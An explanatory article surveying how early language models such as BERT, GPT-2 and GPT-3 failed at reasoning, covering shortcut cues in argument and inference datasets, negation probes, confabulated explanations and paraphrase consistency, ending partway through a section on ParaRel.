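# Reasoning failures of early large language models: weak, inconsistent and confabulated arguments, and how they were documented

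## What the early models were and what counts as a reasoning failure

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict missing or following words in text. The early ones, which appeared between 2018 and early 2022, handled language fluently but often reasoned badly. In August 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 received a short story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, lists this among 157 trials that they designed to be difficult for such systems.

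That continuation is grammatical and suits the slightly ominous story, but its conclusion doesn't follow from the facts. Researchers documented such failures in eight main lines of work. They tested whether BERT, a 2018 Google model, could pick the missing premise of an argument, and whether models' answers stayed consistent when a question was reworded or negated. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on everyday situations, and GPT-3 on arithmetic and nonsense questions as well. They also examined explanations from models trained to explain themselves, the reasons GPT-3 gave for its own answers, and the reasons it gave for both a statement and its opposite. The strength of this evidence depends on how each test was designed. How far the findings apply to later models is a separate question, because those models differ in training as well as size.

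### Filling blanks and continuing text

BERT came out in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by hiding a random 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text and having the network restore them from the words on both sides. Given "The cup fell off the table and ___ on the floor", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with "broke" presumably near the top. The training text was about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

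BERT fills in blanks and does not write essays, so researchers usually tested it after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They added a small output layer and then adjusted all the parameters on labelled examples, such as pairs of sentences marked "contradiction" or "no contradiction". For each result in the paper, this took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a Google machine for this kind of computation. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of BERT, which produced only a label, without reasons.

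A fine-tuned model with a high score has found something that predicts the labels, but that may be a spurious cue. For example, if "not" appears mostly in the contradictory pairs, a model can score well by spotting "not". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) warned that the potential to exploit such cues grows as models become more expressive and their training data narrower.

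GPT-2 and GPT-3 could write pages of text from left to right by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far and adding it to the end. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, already mentioned "world modeling failures", such as writing about fires burning under water.

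GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It also changed how people used these systems. Brown and colleagues put each task into the prompt, the text that a model continues or answers, without fine-tuning the model. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their tests, followed by an unsolved one. For example, if a prompt lists twenty English words with their French translations and then a twenty-first English word, the likely continuation is a French word. The model's parameters do not change. A prompt with one example is called "one-shot", and an instruction without examples is called "zero-shot".

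Prompting a model without task-specific training makes it less likely to learn the quirks of one dataset, but the result depends on how the prompt is worded.

It also depends on temperature, the setting for randomness in the output. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting the software takes the token with the highest score. "You are now dead" was generated at temperature 0. At 0.7, with some other settings also changed, the same prompt led to a story in which the drinker survives and stops only because of the look on a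 brother's face. A single continuation at a higher temperature is therefore only one of many possible results. Temperature 0 removes this randomness, but choosing the most likely token at every step may not produce the most likely sentence.

### Instruction tuning, and where "early" ends

Training a model to predict the next word does not make it answer questions, since a question on a web page may be followed by an answer or by more questions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for paying users on 27 January 2022. According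 to a footnote in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), these models were trained slightly differently from the research versions.

Two of these instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, appear repeatedly in the tests. ("Davinci" was OpenAI's name for the full-size GPT-3.) *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs their history from OpenAI's documentation. Both were fine-tuned in the same way, on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven. But they were built on different base models, although their names suggest a minor update. Text-davinci-001 started from the original davinci, and text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002, a model whose training data included billions of lines of computer code.

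| Model | Date | Parameters | What it does or how it differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | October 2018 | 110 or 340 million | Fills blanks; researchers fine-tune it for each task |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Continues text |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | May 2020 | 175 billion | Continues text; takes tasks through the prompt |
| text-davinci-001 | default by January 2022 | not stated | GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions |
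| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | not stated | Same tuning method on a base trained on text and code |

"Early" describes how developers trained a model, and the date of a test is only a rough guide to that. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that very large models solved many more word problems when the examples in the prompt spelled out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Because this method changes only the prompt, the original GPT-3 is still an early model even in an experiment from late 2022. OpenAI's o1 models, which the company trained from 2024 on to reason at length before answering, are clearly not early models.

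Text-davinci-002 is a borderline case. OpenAI has not documented which tasks it used in fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot rule out that the model was trained on worked solutions. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found that explanations in the prompt helped it much more than they helped the older models. They could find no publication or blog post that explained the difference, and they hesitated to draw scientific conclusions from its results. Their caution seems right, because when a failure in davinci mostly disappears in text-davinci-002, nobody outside OpenAI can say which change in training removed it.

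### Weak, inconsistent and confabulated arguments

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as any case where a model's responses "significantly diverge from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". It separates tasks that a model plainly does badly from tasks that it seems to do well until someone makes a small change. The definition also includes errors of ignorance, such as naming the wrong capital of Australia, which may involve no reasoning at all. Most of the cases from 2018 to 2022 are narrower and concern how one statement relates to another.

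An argument is weak when its reason does not support its claim. An example is "The library should stay open on Sundays, because it has stood on Mill Street since 1962." Both halves might be true, and the sentence sounds like an argument because both are about the library. But it lacks a premise that would make the building's age relevant to its opening hours. Philosophers of argument call such a premise a warrant. People usually leave the warrant unstated because the listener can supply it, but in this case there is no sensible warrant to supply.

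A model is inconsistent when two or more of its statements cannot all be true, even if each could be true on its own. For example, it might answer yes to both "Are all the shops on this street closed on Sundays?" and "Is any shop on this street open on Sundays?" A model can also contradict itself by answering two wordings of one question differently, or by giving an explanation that conflicts with its answer. It may do well on one of these kinds of consistency and badly on another.

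A confabulated argument rests on a made-up reason. For example, a prompt might say that a blue train arrives at 10:45 and a red train at 11:00, and ask which arrives first. The model answers, "The blue train, because it is an express." The answer is correct, but the prompt doesn't mention an express. If the model always names the train listed first, whatever the times, then the reason also has nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

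The term "confabulation" comes from clinical medicine, where neurologists and psychiatrists around 1900 used it to describe invented memories in patients with severe memory loss. Many of these patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. A patient who had not left the ward might, when asked about the previous day, describe a business trip in detail with no intention to deceive. Psychologists later extended the term to invented reasons. The classic evidence for these is a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers raised it. Nisbett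 and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using common ideas about what would be a sensible cause, because they cannot directly observe the actual cause.

The comparison with a language model is strongest on this point. Next-word training rewards a model for producing the kind of reason people tend to write after a given kind of answer, not for accurately reporting the computation inside the network. A model can therefore give common, sensible-sounding reasons, much as the shoppers did, and readers can't tell from the wording whether those reasons describe how it reached its answer.

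The comparison with human confabulation is weaker in other respects. A confabulating patient believes the story, which distinguishes confabulation from lying, but whether GPT-3 believed anything is contested. Its text can be called "sincere-sounding" without settling that question. The clinical term also implies damage to an ability that healthy people have, and no version of GPT-3 reported its own workings correctly. Finally, Nisbett and Wilson could call the shoppers' reasons mistaken because they had arranged the stockings themselves and found that position affected the choice. For most answers from a language model, no one has that kind of knowledge about the cause.

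### Plausible, faithful and factual explanations

Whether an explanation is any good depends on what a reader wants from it. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, a faithful one reports what actually produced the answer, and a factual one agrees with the text the model received. Three possible explanations for the answer "the blue train", from the model that always picks the first train in the list, show how these qualities come apart:

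| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Factual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "10:45 is earlier than 11:00." | yes | no | yes |
| "It is an express." | to a careless reader | no | no |
| "It comes first in the list." | no | yes | yes |

The top row is the troublesome one because a teacher would mark it correct, and a user who relied on it would trust the model with the next timetable, where the later train might be listed first. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes the same distinction between a correct explanation, which gives a sound argument for the answer, and a faithful one, which describes the model's decision process. Camburu notes that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a bad model or distrust a good one.

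Ye and Durrett use slightly different terms. They check whether an explanation is factual and whether it is "consistent", meaning that a human reader judges that the answer follows from it. Consistency is close to plausibility, and neither check measures faithfulness. The order of the text is a partial clue to faithfulness. When a model at temperature 0 writes its answer before its explanation, the words of the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though they might still describe its cause accurately. When the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer but does not necessarily do so.

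All this makes a wrong answer hard to interpret on its own. If a model says that the red train arrives first, it may have compared the times badly, followed the position in the list, or never treated the prompt as a question. The last was a real possibility with GPT-3. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their zero-shot prompts, the share of davinci's outputs that they could read as an answer fell steeply on most of the datasets they tried, so a low score under those conditions is weak evidence about reasoning.

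Written-out steps make reasoning failures somewhat easier to identify. Wei and colleagues read 100 solutions to word problems by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Of 50 solutions with the right answer, two reached it by coincidence through faulty steps. Of 50 with the wrong answer, 46% were nearly correct, with only a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the rest had serious faults of understanding or coherence. A test that scores only final answers would not distinguish the near misses from the serious faults, or the two lucky solutions from the sound ones.

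When a model's explanations contradict each other, Camburu points out, the flaw may be in how the model decides, in how faithfully the explanations describe the decision, or in both. Researchers therefore have to look at more than the answer. They can check whether the stated reason supports the claim, or rephrase the question and compare the responses. To show that a reason played no part in an answer, they have to run an experiment that varies the suspected real cause, such as swapping the order of the trains.

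## BERT on the missing premises of arguments

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test of warrants, the usually unstated premises that connect a reason to a claim. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and the model has to choose the warrant that completes the argument. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which means people can avoid Google by switching. The alternative is "All other search engines redirect to Google". In that case people couldn't avoid Google by switching, and the same reason would fit the opposite claim, that Google is a harmful monopoly.

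With R for the reason, C for the claim, W for the right warrant and A for the alternative, every item follows the same pattern:

R and W → C

R and A → not C

The right warrant is the premise an argument depends on, even if that premise is false or silly. For example, one commenter argued that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, although most people drink milk as children. The right warrant there is "milk is similar to marijuana".

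The arguments came from readers' comments on 188 debates in the *New York Times*. Paid crowdworkers first wrote the alternative warrant, then changed as little of it as possible to produce the right one. This kept the wording of the two warrants close, so that a model could not just pick the one that shared more words with the argument. It probably also left clues to the right answer, because the easiest way to reverse a sentence is often to add or remove a "not". Habernal and colleagues suspected that rewriting had made the right warrant slightly less coherent, so one of their baselines was a simple language model that chose the *less* likely of the two. It scored 61.7% on the development items, which researchers use for tuning, but exactly 50% on the test items.

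The finished dataset has 1,970 items: 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing. When 173 people each answered ten of the test questions, they averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. The best neural network in the original experiments reached 56%. In a public competition in 2018, only one system exceeded 60%.

BERT did much better. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 20 times, each from a different random starting point. BERT scored each warrant separately, reading it together with the reason and claim, and the higher score decided the answer. The best run reached 77%, less than three points below the human average of 79.8%. That average covers all 173 participants, although Niven and Kao describe it as the score of untrained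 people. Scores rose with training, so untrained people must have averaged somewhat less, even closer to BERT's best run.

The median score over the 20 runs was 71.2%, about level with the winner of the 2018 competition, and in five runs BERT failed to learn the task at all. The result still surprised Niven and Kao, because to solve the Google item, a reader has to know that Google is a search engine and understand what redirection has to do with monopoly, and nobody had given BERT that knowledge. They looked at the items that were easy for BERT and noticed that certain words in the warrants, above all "not", seemed to indicate the correct answer.

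### Measuring a cue

Niven and Kao defined three quantities for any word or word pair *k* in a dataset of *n* items:

Applicability: α_k = number of items where *k* occurs in exactly one of the two warrants

Productivity: π_k = (number of those items where the warrant containing *k* is the right one) / α_k

Coverage: ξ_k = α_k / n

Productivity measures how often the cue is right when it can be used, and coverage measures how often it can be used. With two options, a productivity of 0.5 is worthless and anything above that helps. Here is an invented dataset of five items, with the claims and reasons left out because the formulas ignore them:

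| Item | Right warrant | Alternative warrant | "not" in exactly one? | Does "not" mark the right one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trams do not pollute | Trams pollute | yes | yes |
| 2 | Pupils do not like homework | Pupils like homework | yes | yes |
| 3 | Parks attract visitors | Parks do not attract visitors | yes | no |
| 4 | Exams are not fair | Exams are not useful | no | – |
| 5 | Few voters read manifestos | Most voters read manifestos | no | – |

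The word "not" has an applicability of 3, a productivity of 2/3 (about 0.67) and a coverage of 3/5 (0.60). Now suppose a model chooses the warrant with "not" whenever it can and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

ξπ + (1 − ξ) / 2 = 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 / 2 ≈ 0.60

so it would get 60% without reading a single argument. The next table gives the real productivity and coverage of "not", with the expected accuracy of this rule worked out from the same formula.

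| Part of the dataset | Productivity | Coverage | Expected accuracy of the "not" rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

The test row matters most, because BERT's 77% is a score on the test items. There the rule is barely better than chance, so BERT can't have reached 77%, or even 71%, just by looking for "not". If it relied on cues, it must have combined many of them. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They counted only single words and pairs, so there may be subtler patterns. Counting can show that shortcuts were available, but experiments are needed to find out whether BERT used them.

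### Taking the argument away

Niven and Kao next trained BERT on incomplete items. Removing both the reason and the claim leaves no argument for a warrant to complete, so a model that depends on the argument should drop to about 50% accuracy.

| What BERT received | Median | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason, claim and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
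| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

BERT's median accuracy dropped very little when it saw only the warrants, keeping 17.5 of its 21.2 points above chance. BERT could therefore achieve most of its success on this test without seeing the rest of the argument, although the experiment doesn't show which features made this possible. Some of them may not be single words. A reader who knows that other search engines don't redirect to Google could pick that warrant because it is true, without seeing the claim.

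Niven and Kao went further and concluded that cues explain BERT's entire score of 77.0%. BERT's best run with only the warrants scored 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by 3.8 points and adding the claim raised it by 2.0, which together account for the remaining 5.8 points.

The sum is weak evidence. With medians instead of the best runs, adding the reason lowers the score by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2. The same calculation then predicts 40.2% for the complete items, but the actual median was 71.2%. Many of the runs on incomplete items probably failed to train, which would explain the low medians but also make the best runs a small and lucky selection. The 2.0 points for the claim in the original sum amount to nine of the 444 test items. Gains from different parts of an argument also need not add up, since the cues in them may overlap.

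Another problem is that the gain from the reason may not be spurious. When Habernal and colleagues built the dataset, they kept only reasons that crowdworkers thought pointed towards one of the two opposing claims, so someone who saw the reason and both warrants could often guess the missing claim and then work out the answer properly. BERT may not have done this, but this experiment cannot rule out that it did.

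### Negating the claim

A better test keeps the whole argument but reverses its claim. The alternative warrant supports the opposite claim by design, so Niven and Kao could make a second version of every item by negating the claim and swapping the labels on the warrants. In the second version of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. They call the combined set of original and reversed items an adversarial dataset, meaning one designed to defeat a suspected shortcut.

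Any rule that uses only the warrants, or only the warrants and the reason, selects the same warrant in both twins. It is therefore right once and wrong once, so its accuracy over the pair is exactly 50%. Every word in the warrants now has a productivity of 0.5, including any cue that nobody has thought to count.

In one of two experiments with this dataset, Niven and Kao trained models on the original items and tested them on the adversarial set. They reported that all the results were worse than chance but gave no exact figures. A model that had learned to match warrants to claims would have changed its choice when the claim changed and kept most of its score.

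In the other experiment, they trained BERT from scratch on adversarial items and tested it on the adversarial set. This produced the most widely quoted figures, a median of 50.5% and a best run of 53.3%. The best run is consistent with guessing. If 20 people answered the 888 items of the doubled test set by tossing coins, the highest score would typically be about 53%.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than the sum of best runs, because they leave the suspected cues in place and change only what should decide the answer. But they support different conclusions. The models trained on the original items evidently got their scores from cues. After adversarial training removed the shortcuts, BERT did not learn the task from about 2,400 items, perhaps partly because the dataset was small. Habernal and colleagues had already added opposite claims to their own training data, and their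 networks also fell to chance accuracy. They suspected the opposing claims were too similar in wording for the networks to tell apart. That could have hampered BERT too, since a single negation in the claim now reversed the right answer.

Niven and Kao wrote that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair description of the copies they fine-tuned, but it would be too strong as a claim about what BERT could learn from other data.

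They also called BERT "a very strong learner". On the items it found easy, it relied less on "not" than two simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore that word and use other cues. This fits the warning by Brown and colleagues about more expressive models. For test designers, it means that a score on a flawed dataset may rise even if the model handles arguments no better.

### Shortcuts in sentence pairs

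The problem was not peculiar to one small dataset. A few months earlier, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had studied BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, and it scored 84% on the usual test. They then checked it for three shortcuts, using a new test set called HANS:

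| Shortcut | What it assumes | Where it fails | BERT, when the right answer is "entailment" | BERT, when it is not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
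| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT predicted "entailment" for almost every item. This bias is clear when the results are split by correct answer, but not from the overall average of about 55%, which looks like guessing. BERT got every item wrong in which only the subject and object had changed places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

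People also made mistakes on HANS, but they were almost equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). These figures come from 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76% overall. McCoy and colleagues had excluded another 105 participants for missing very easy control questions, so the results cover only the more careful half. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The training data may explain BERT's bias. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one, a productivity of 0.89 in Niven and Kao's terms. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut ("a lone negation means contradiction") while keeping the first. Once a model has learned a rule that is usually right, few training errors remain that would push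 it to learn the grammar behind the exceptions. However, the 2,419 pairs are well under 1% of MNLI, and the shortcut probably drew support from many other pairs in which most of the words overlap, which the count doesn't cover.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the data, since earlier work had found that the same version of BERT could handle grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. To test this, they added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training set. BERT's accuracy then rose to 100% in all six columns of results.

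Since the new examples used the same sentence patterns as the test, BERT might only have memorised the patterns. The researchers therefore repeated the training with some patterns withheld. BERT did well on some of these, recognising in 84% of cases that "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail their active counterparts. The remaining training examples still contained passives that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise always means "no entailment".

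The exact percentages also vary by chance between fine-tuned copies of the same model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT that had very similar scores on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, and from 0% to 66% on the items with swapped subjects and objects. Results on the other five categories of HANS were fairly stable. The 0% for swapped subjects and objects therefore describes one fine-tuned copy, but the general bias towards "entailment" is much better established.

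### How later models do

Later papers often cite such failures without making clear which models they concern, which the researcher Samuel Bowman has criticised. There is little evidence on how newer models perform on the argument task. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested several models without fine-tuning them. They joined the reason, each warrant and the claim into a sentence, and took the sentence with the higher average probability per word as the model's answer. On the adversarial version, BERT Large scored 51.7% and RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with the same design but much more training text, scored 59.9%. RoBERTa could not have learned cues from the training items, and preferring certain warrants regardless of the claim would have earned it only 50%. Its small advantage over that score must come from how the warrants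 and claims fit together, though this could still reflect wording, such as a preference for matching negations.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) included the original task among 46 tests for recent models. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, did best on the five reasoning tasks, averaging 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this average also covers much harder formats, such as sorting fallacies into 13 types, and the published tables give no separate score for choosing a warrant. No current leading model seems to have a published score on the adversarial version, so these results do not show whether the weakness that Niven and Kao found has gone.

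Larger models and longer training improved performance on the word-overlap items in HANS, according to *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022). In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) prompted six Llama and Mistral models, with up to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The models did poorly when the prompt contained no solved examples. A single example improved their accuracy sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and the researchers found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. However, their accuracy figures combine entailment and non-entailment items. Separate scores for non-entailment, where BERT did very badly, would be needed to tell whether the old bias towards "entailment" has disappeared.

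## Negated and reworded statements: models that contradict themselves

Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT before testing it, as did McCoy and colleagues, so flaws in the fine-tuning data explain part of what both teams found. Other researchers tested BERT without fine-tuning it, by giving it sentences with a missing word and checking which words it ranked as most likely.

This method makes contradictions easy to spot, even for a reader who knows nothing about the subject. If a model completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", one of the two sentences must be false. A consistent model changes its answer when "not" reverses a statement and keeps its answer when only the wording changes, but BERT often failed to do either.

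### Adding "not"

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) built a test of negation from the materials of a 1983 study of human readers by Ira Fischler and colleagues. It has 72 sentences, four for each of 18 nouns. The four about robins are "A robin is a bird", "A robin is a tree", "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". Ettinger gave BERT each sentence without its last word.

BERT did well on the affirmative sentences. For all 18 nouns, the right category was among its top five predictions. The larger version of BERT ranked the category first for only eight nouns, but its first guesses for the other ten all repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but not very informative.

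Ettinger tested whether BERT gave the true ending of "A robin is not a" ("tree") a higher probability than the false one ("bird"). BERT's first guess wasn't scored, because many words could truthfully complete the sentence. BERT did not favor the true ending for any of the nouns tested. For the robin sentence, BERT-large's five most likely endings were, in order, "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly", so the two false ones came first.

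Ettinger also tried 16 items from a later study that compared natural-sounding negations with odd ones. The table shows how often BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability.

| Type of sentence | Example | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple category | A robin is (not) a bird/tree | 100% | 0% |
| Natural | Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very difficult/easy | 75% | 100% |
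| Less natural | Vitamins and proteins are (not) very good/bad | 75% | 0% |

Ettinger thought that BERT had probably just seen more sentences like the natural ones in training. The scores for these extra items differ in steps of 12.5 points, which implies that each score is based on only eight sentences. BERT could still give opposites as its top two endings, as it did with "difficult" and "easy" for "Most smokers find that quitting is very".

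Fischler's human readers had also overlooked the "not", at least for a moment. The researchers recorded the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which is usually stronger when the word is unexpected. After "A robin is not a", the response was weaker for "bird" than for "tree", even though "bird" makes the sentence false. People recognize that it is false once they consider it, and classic theories of negation hold that readers first take in the statement without the "not" and then correct it. BERT has no later stage for such a correction, because its word probabilities are its final answer. Ettinger chose these sentences because they are likely to mislead any system that relies on the association between "robin" and "bird".

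Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a much larger scale. They took 42,867 facts from LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences with a blank, and inserted "not" or a similar word into each one. Some of BERT-large's top-ranked answers are below, with approximate percentages because the paper gives the probabilities as rounded logarithms.

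| Sentence | First answer | First answer with "not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds can ___ | fly (61%) | fly (74%) |
| A beagle is a type of ___ | dog (90%) | dog (82%) |
| Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___ | Moscow (30%) | Moscow (30%) |
| Lexus is owned by ___ | Toyota (25%) | Ferrari (37%) |

BERT was slightly more confident that birds cannot fly than that they can. But it sometimes changed its answer sensibly, as in the Lexus example.

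Kassner and Schütze measured this over the whole collection by calculating the overlap, the percentage of facts for which the model's first answer is the same with and without "not". For BERT-large, the overlap was 45.0% on 20,006 facts with one right answer, 31.3% on 2,996 everyday facts like the one about birds, and 0.3% on 1,825 dates of birth. For ELMo, an older type of language model, it was 89.4% on the first group.

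Each case of overlap is a contradiction, but either statement may be the false one. If BERT wrongly names Paris as someone's birthplace and then repeats "Paris" after "was not born in", the negated statement is true. Low overlap does not prove understanding either. Ordinary text rarely contains "not born in" followed by a year, and BERT's answers there were often nonsense, so they rarely matched its answers to the version without "not".

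Kassner and Schütze therefore also compared the models' full rankings of possible words, which were usually very similar with and without "not". A reviewer wondered whether any two sentences of the same form would produce similar rankings. In a check on facts that BERT-large knew, they generally did not. Replacing "Einstein" with "Newton" in a sentence like "Einstein was born in" usually changed the predictions more than adding "not" did. Two groups of facts, one of them dates of birth, were exceptions.

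### What belongs after "not"?

A blank after "not" has no single right filler, which is a difficulty for all these tests. Even people gave the expected word only 58.5% of the time when Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, had them complete a sample from an enlarged version of Ettinger's test. Kassner and Schütze pointed out that BERT also has to put some word in the blank, even where a person would say "I don't know" or "lots of things". They looked for a probability below which an answer could count as "don't know", but no threshold separated the good answers to affirmative statements from the bad answers to negated ones.

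A related problem is that BERT learned to predict what people write, which is different from what is true. People seldom deny that a robin is a tree. They use "not" mostly to reject something a reader might otherwise believe, so words related to robins are a reasonable guess. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank, so BERT could not have been predicting the start of a longer phrase, as in "A robin is not a bird of prey". "A robin is not a bird." is still false, and few people would write it. The way people use "not" helps to explain why training on text gave BERT little reason to learn what the word means. It doesn't show that BERT had learned it, and anyone who used BERT as a source of facts would have got wrong ones.

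Shivagunde and colleagues argued that Ettinger's 18 pairs of sentences were too few, and made two larger sets of 770 and 750 pairs. BERT-large had the right category among its first five guesses for only 65.1% of the affirmative sentences in the first set and 53.8% in the second, compared with 100% in Ettinger's. But adding "not" changed its first guess in 53.5% and 40.3% of the pairs, up from 33.3% in Ettinger's. They concluded that the small test might have made BERT look less sensitive to negation than it was.

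But their measure counts any change. If BERT switched from "robin" to "bird" after "A robin is not a", that would count as sensitivity, even though both answers are false. Text-davinci-002, the later version of GPT-3, changed its first guess in every pair, but the measure doesn't show how often the new guess was true. The larger sets weaken Ettinger's favorable finding about BERT's knowledge of categories more than the unfavorable one about "not".

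Kassner and Schütze tested whether BERT could learn negation at all by training the smaller version from scratch on text about an artificial world of 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. Whenever "x is good" was true, so was "x is not bad". The text had as many negated sentences as affirmative ones, but for 30% of the subjects it included only one of the two kinds, and BERT had to infer the other. BERT filled in about 90% of the blanks correctly in sentences from the training text and about 20% in new ones. When the researchers fine-tuned it on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

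So the network could learn to tell a true sentence from its negation when it was given labels. But the data were very simple, since every false sentence was a true one with a "not" added or removed, and choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than finding the right adjective. The first part of the experiment may be more informative. Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handled "not" badly because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text, but BERT still failed to generalise when negated sentences made up half of the text.

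Kassner and Schütze also found that putting a single misleading word before a sentence could change BERT's answer. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large answered "talk" with a probability of about 82%, and the probability of "fly" fell to 8%. They tested only facts that BERT-large had got right without the extra word, so its accuracy started at 100%. In the largest group of facts, a random word such as "Dinosaurs?" lowered accuracy by 22.1 points, while a word that BERT had already ranked high as an answer lowered it by 59.9 points. The drop was still 41.2 points when 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" separated that word from the test sentence.

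The researchers assumed that a person would ignore the extra word. That seems right for "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", where BERT answered "Microsoft". It is less clear for "Talk? Birds can talk", which would sound natural in a written dialogue and is true of a few birds. BERT could only fill blanks, so its contradictions were single words, whereas GPT-3 could affirm both a statement and its negation and give reasons for each.

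### The same fact in other words

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) studied the opposite case, where the wording changes but the answer should not. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. For example, "[X] was born in [Y]" goes with "[X] is native to [Y]". They replaced X with a name and had the model fill in Y. They measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has only one right answer, and made the task easier by limiting the model to a list of suitable answers.

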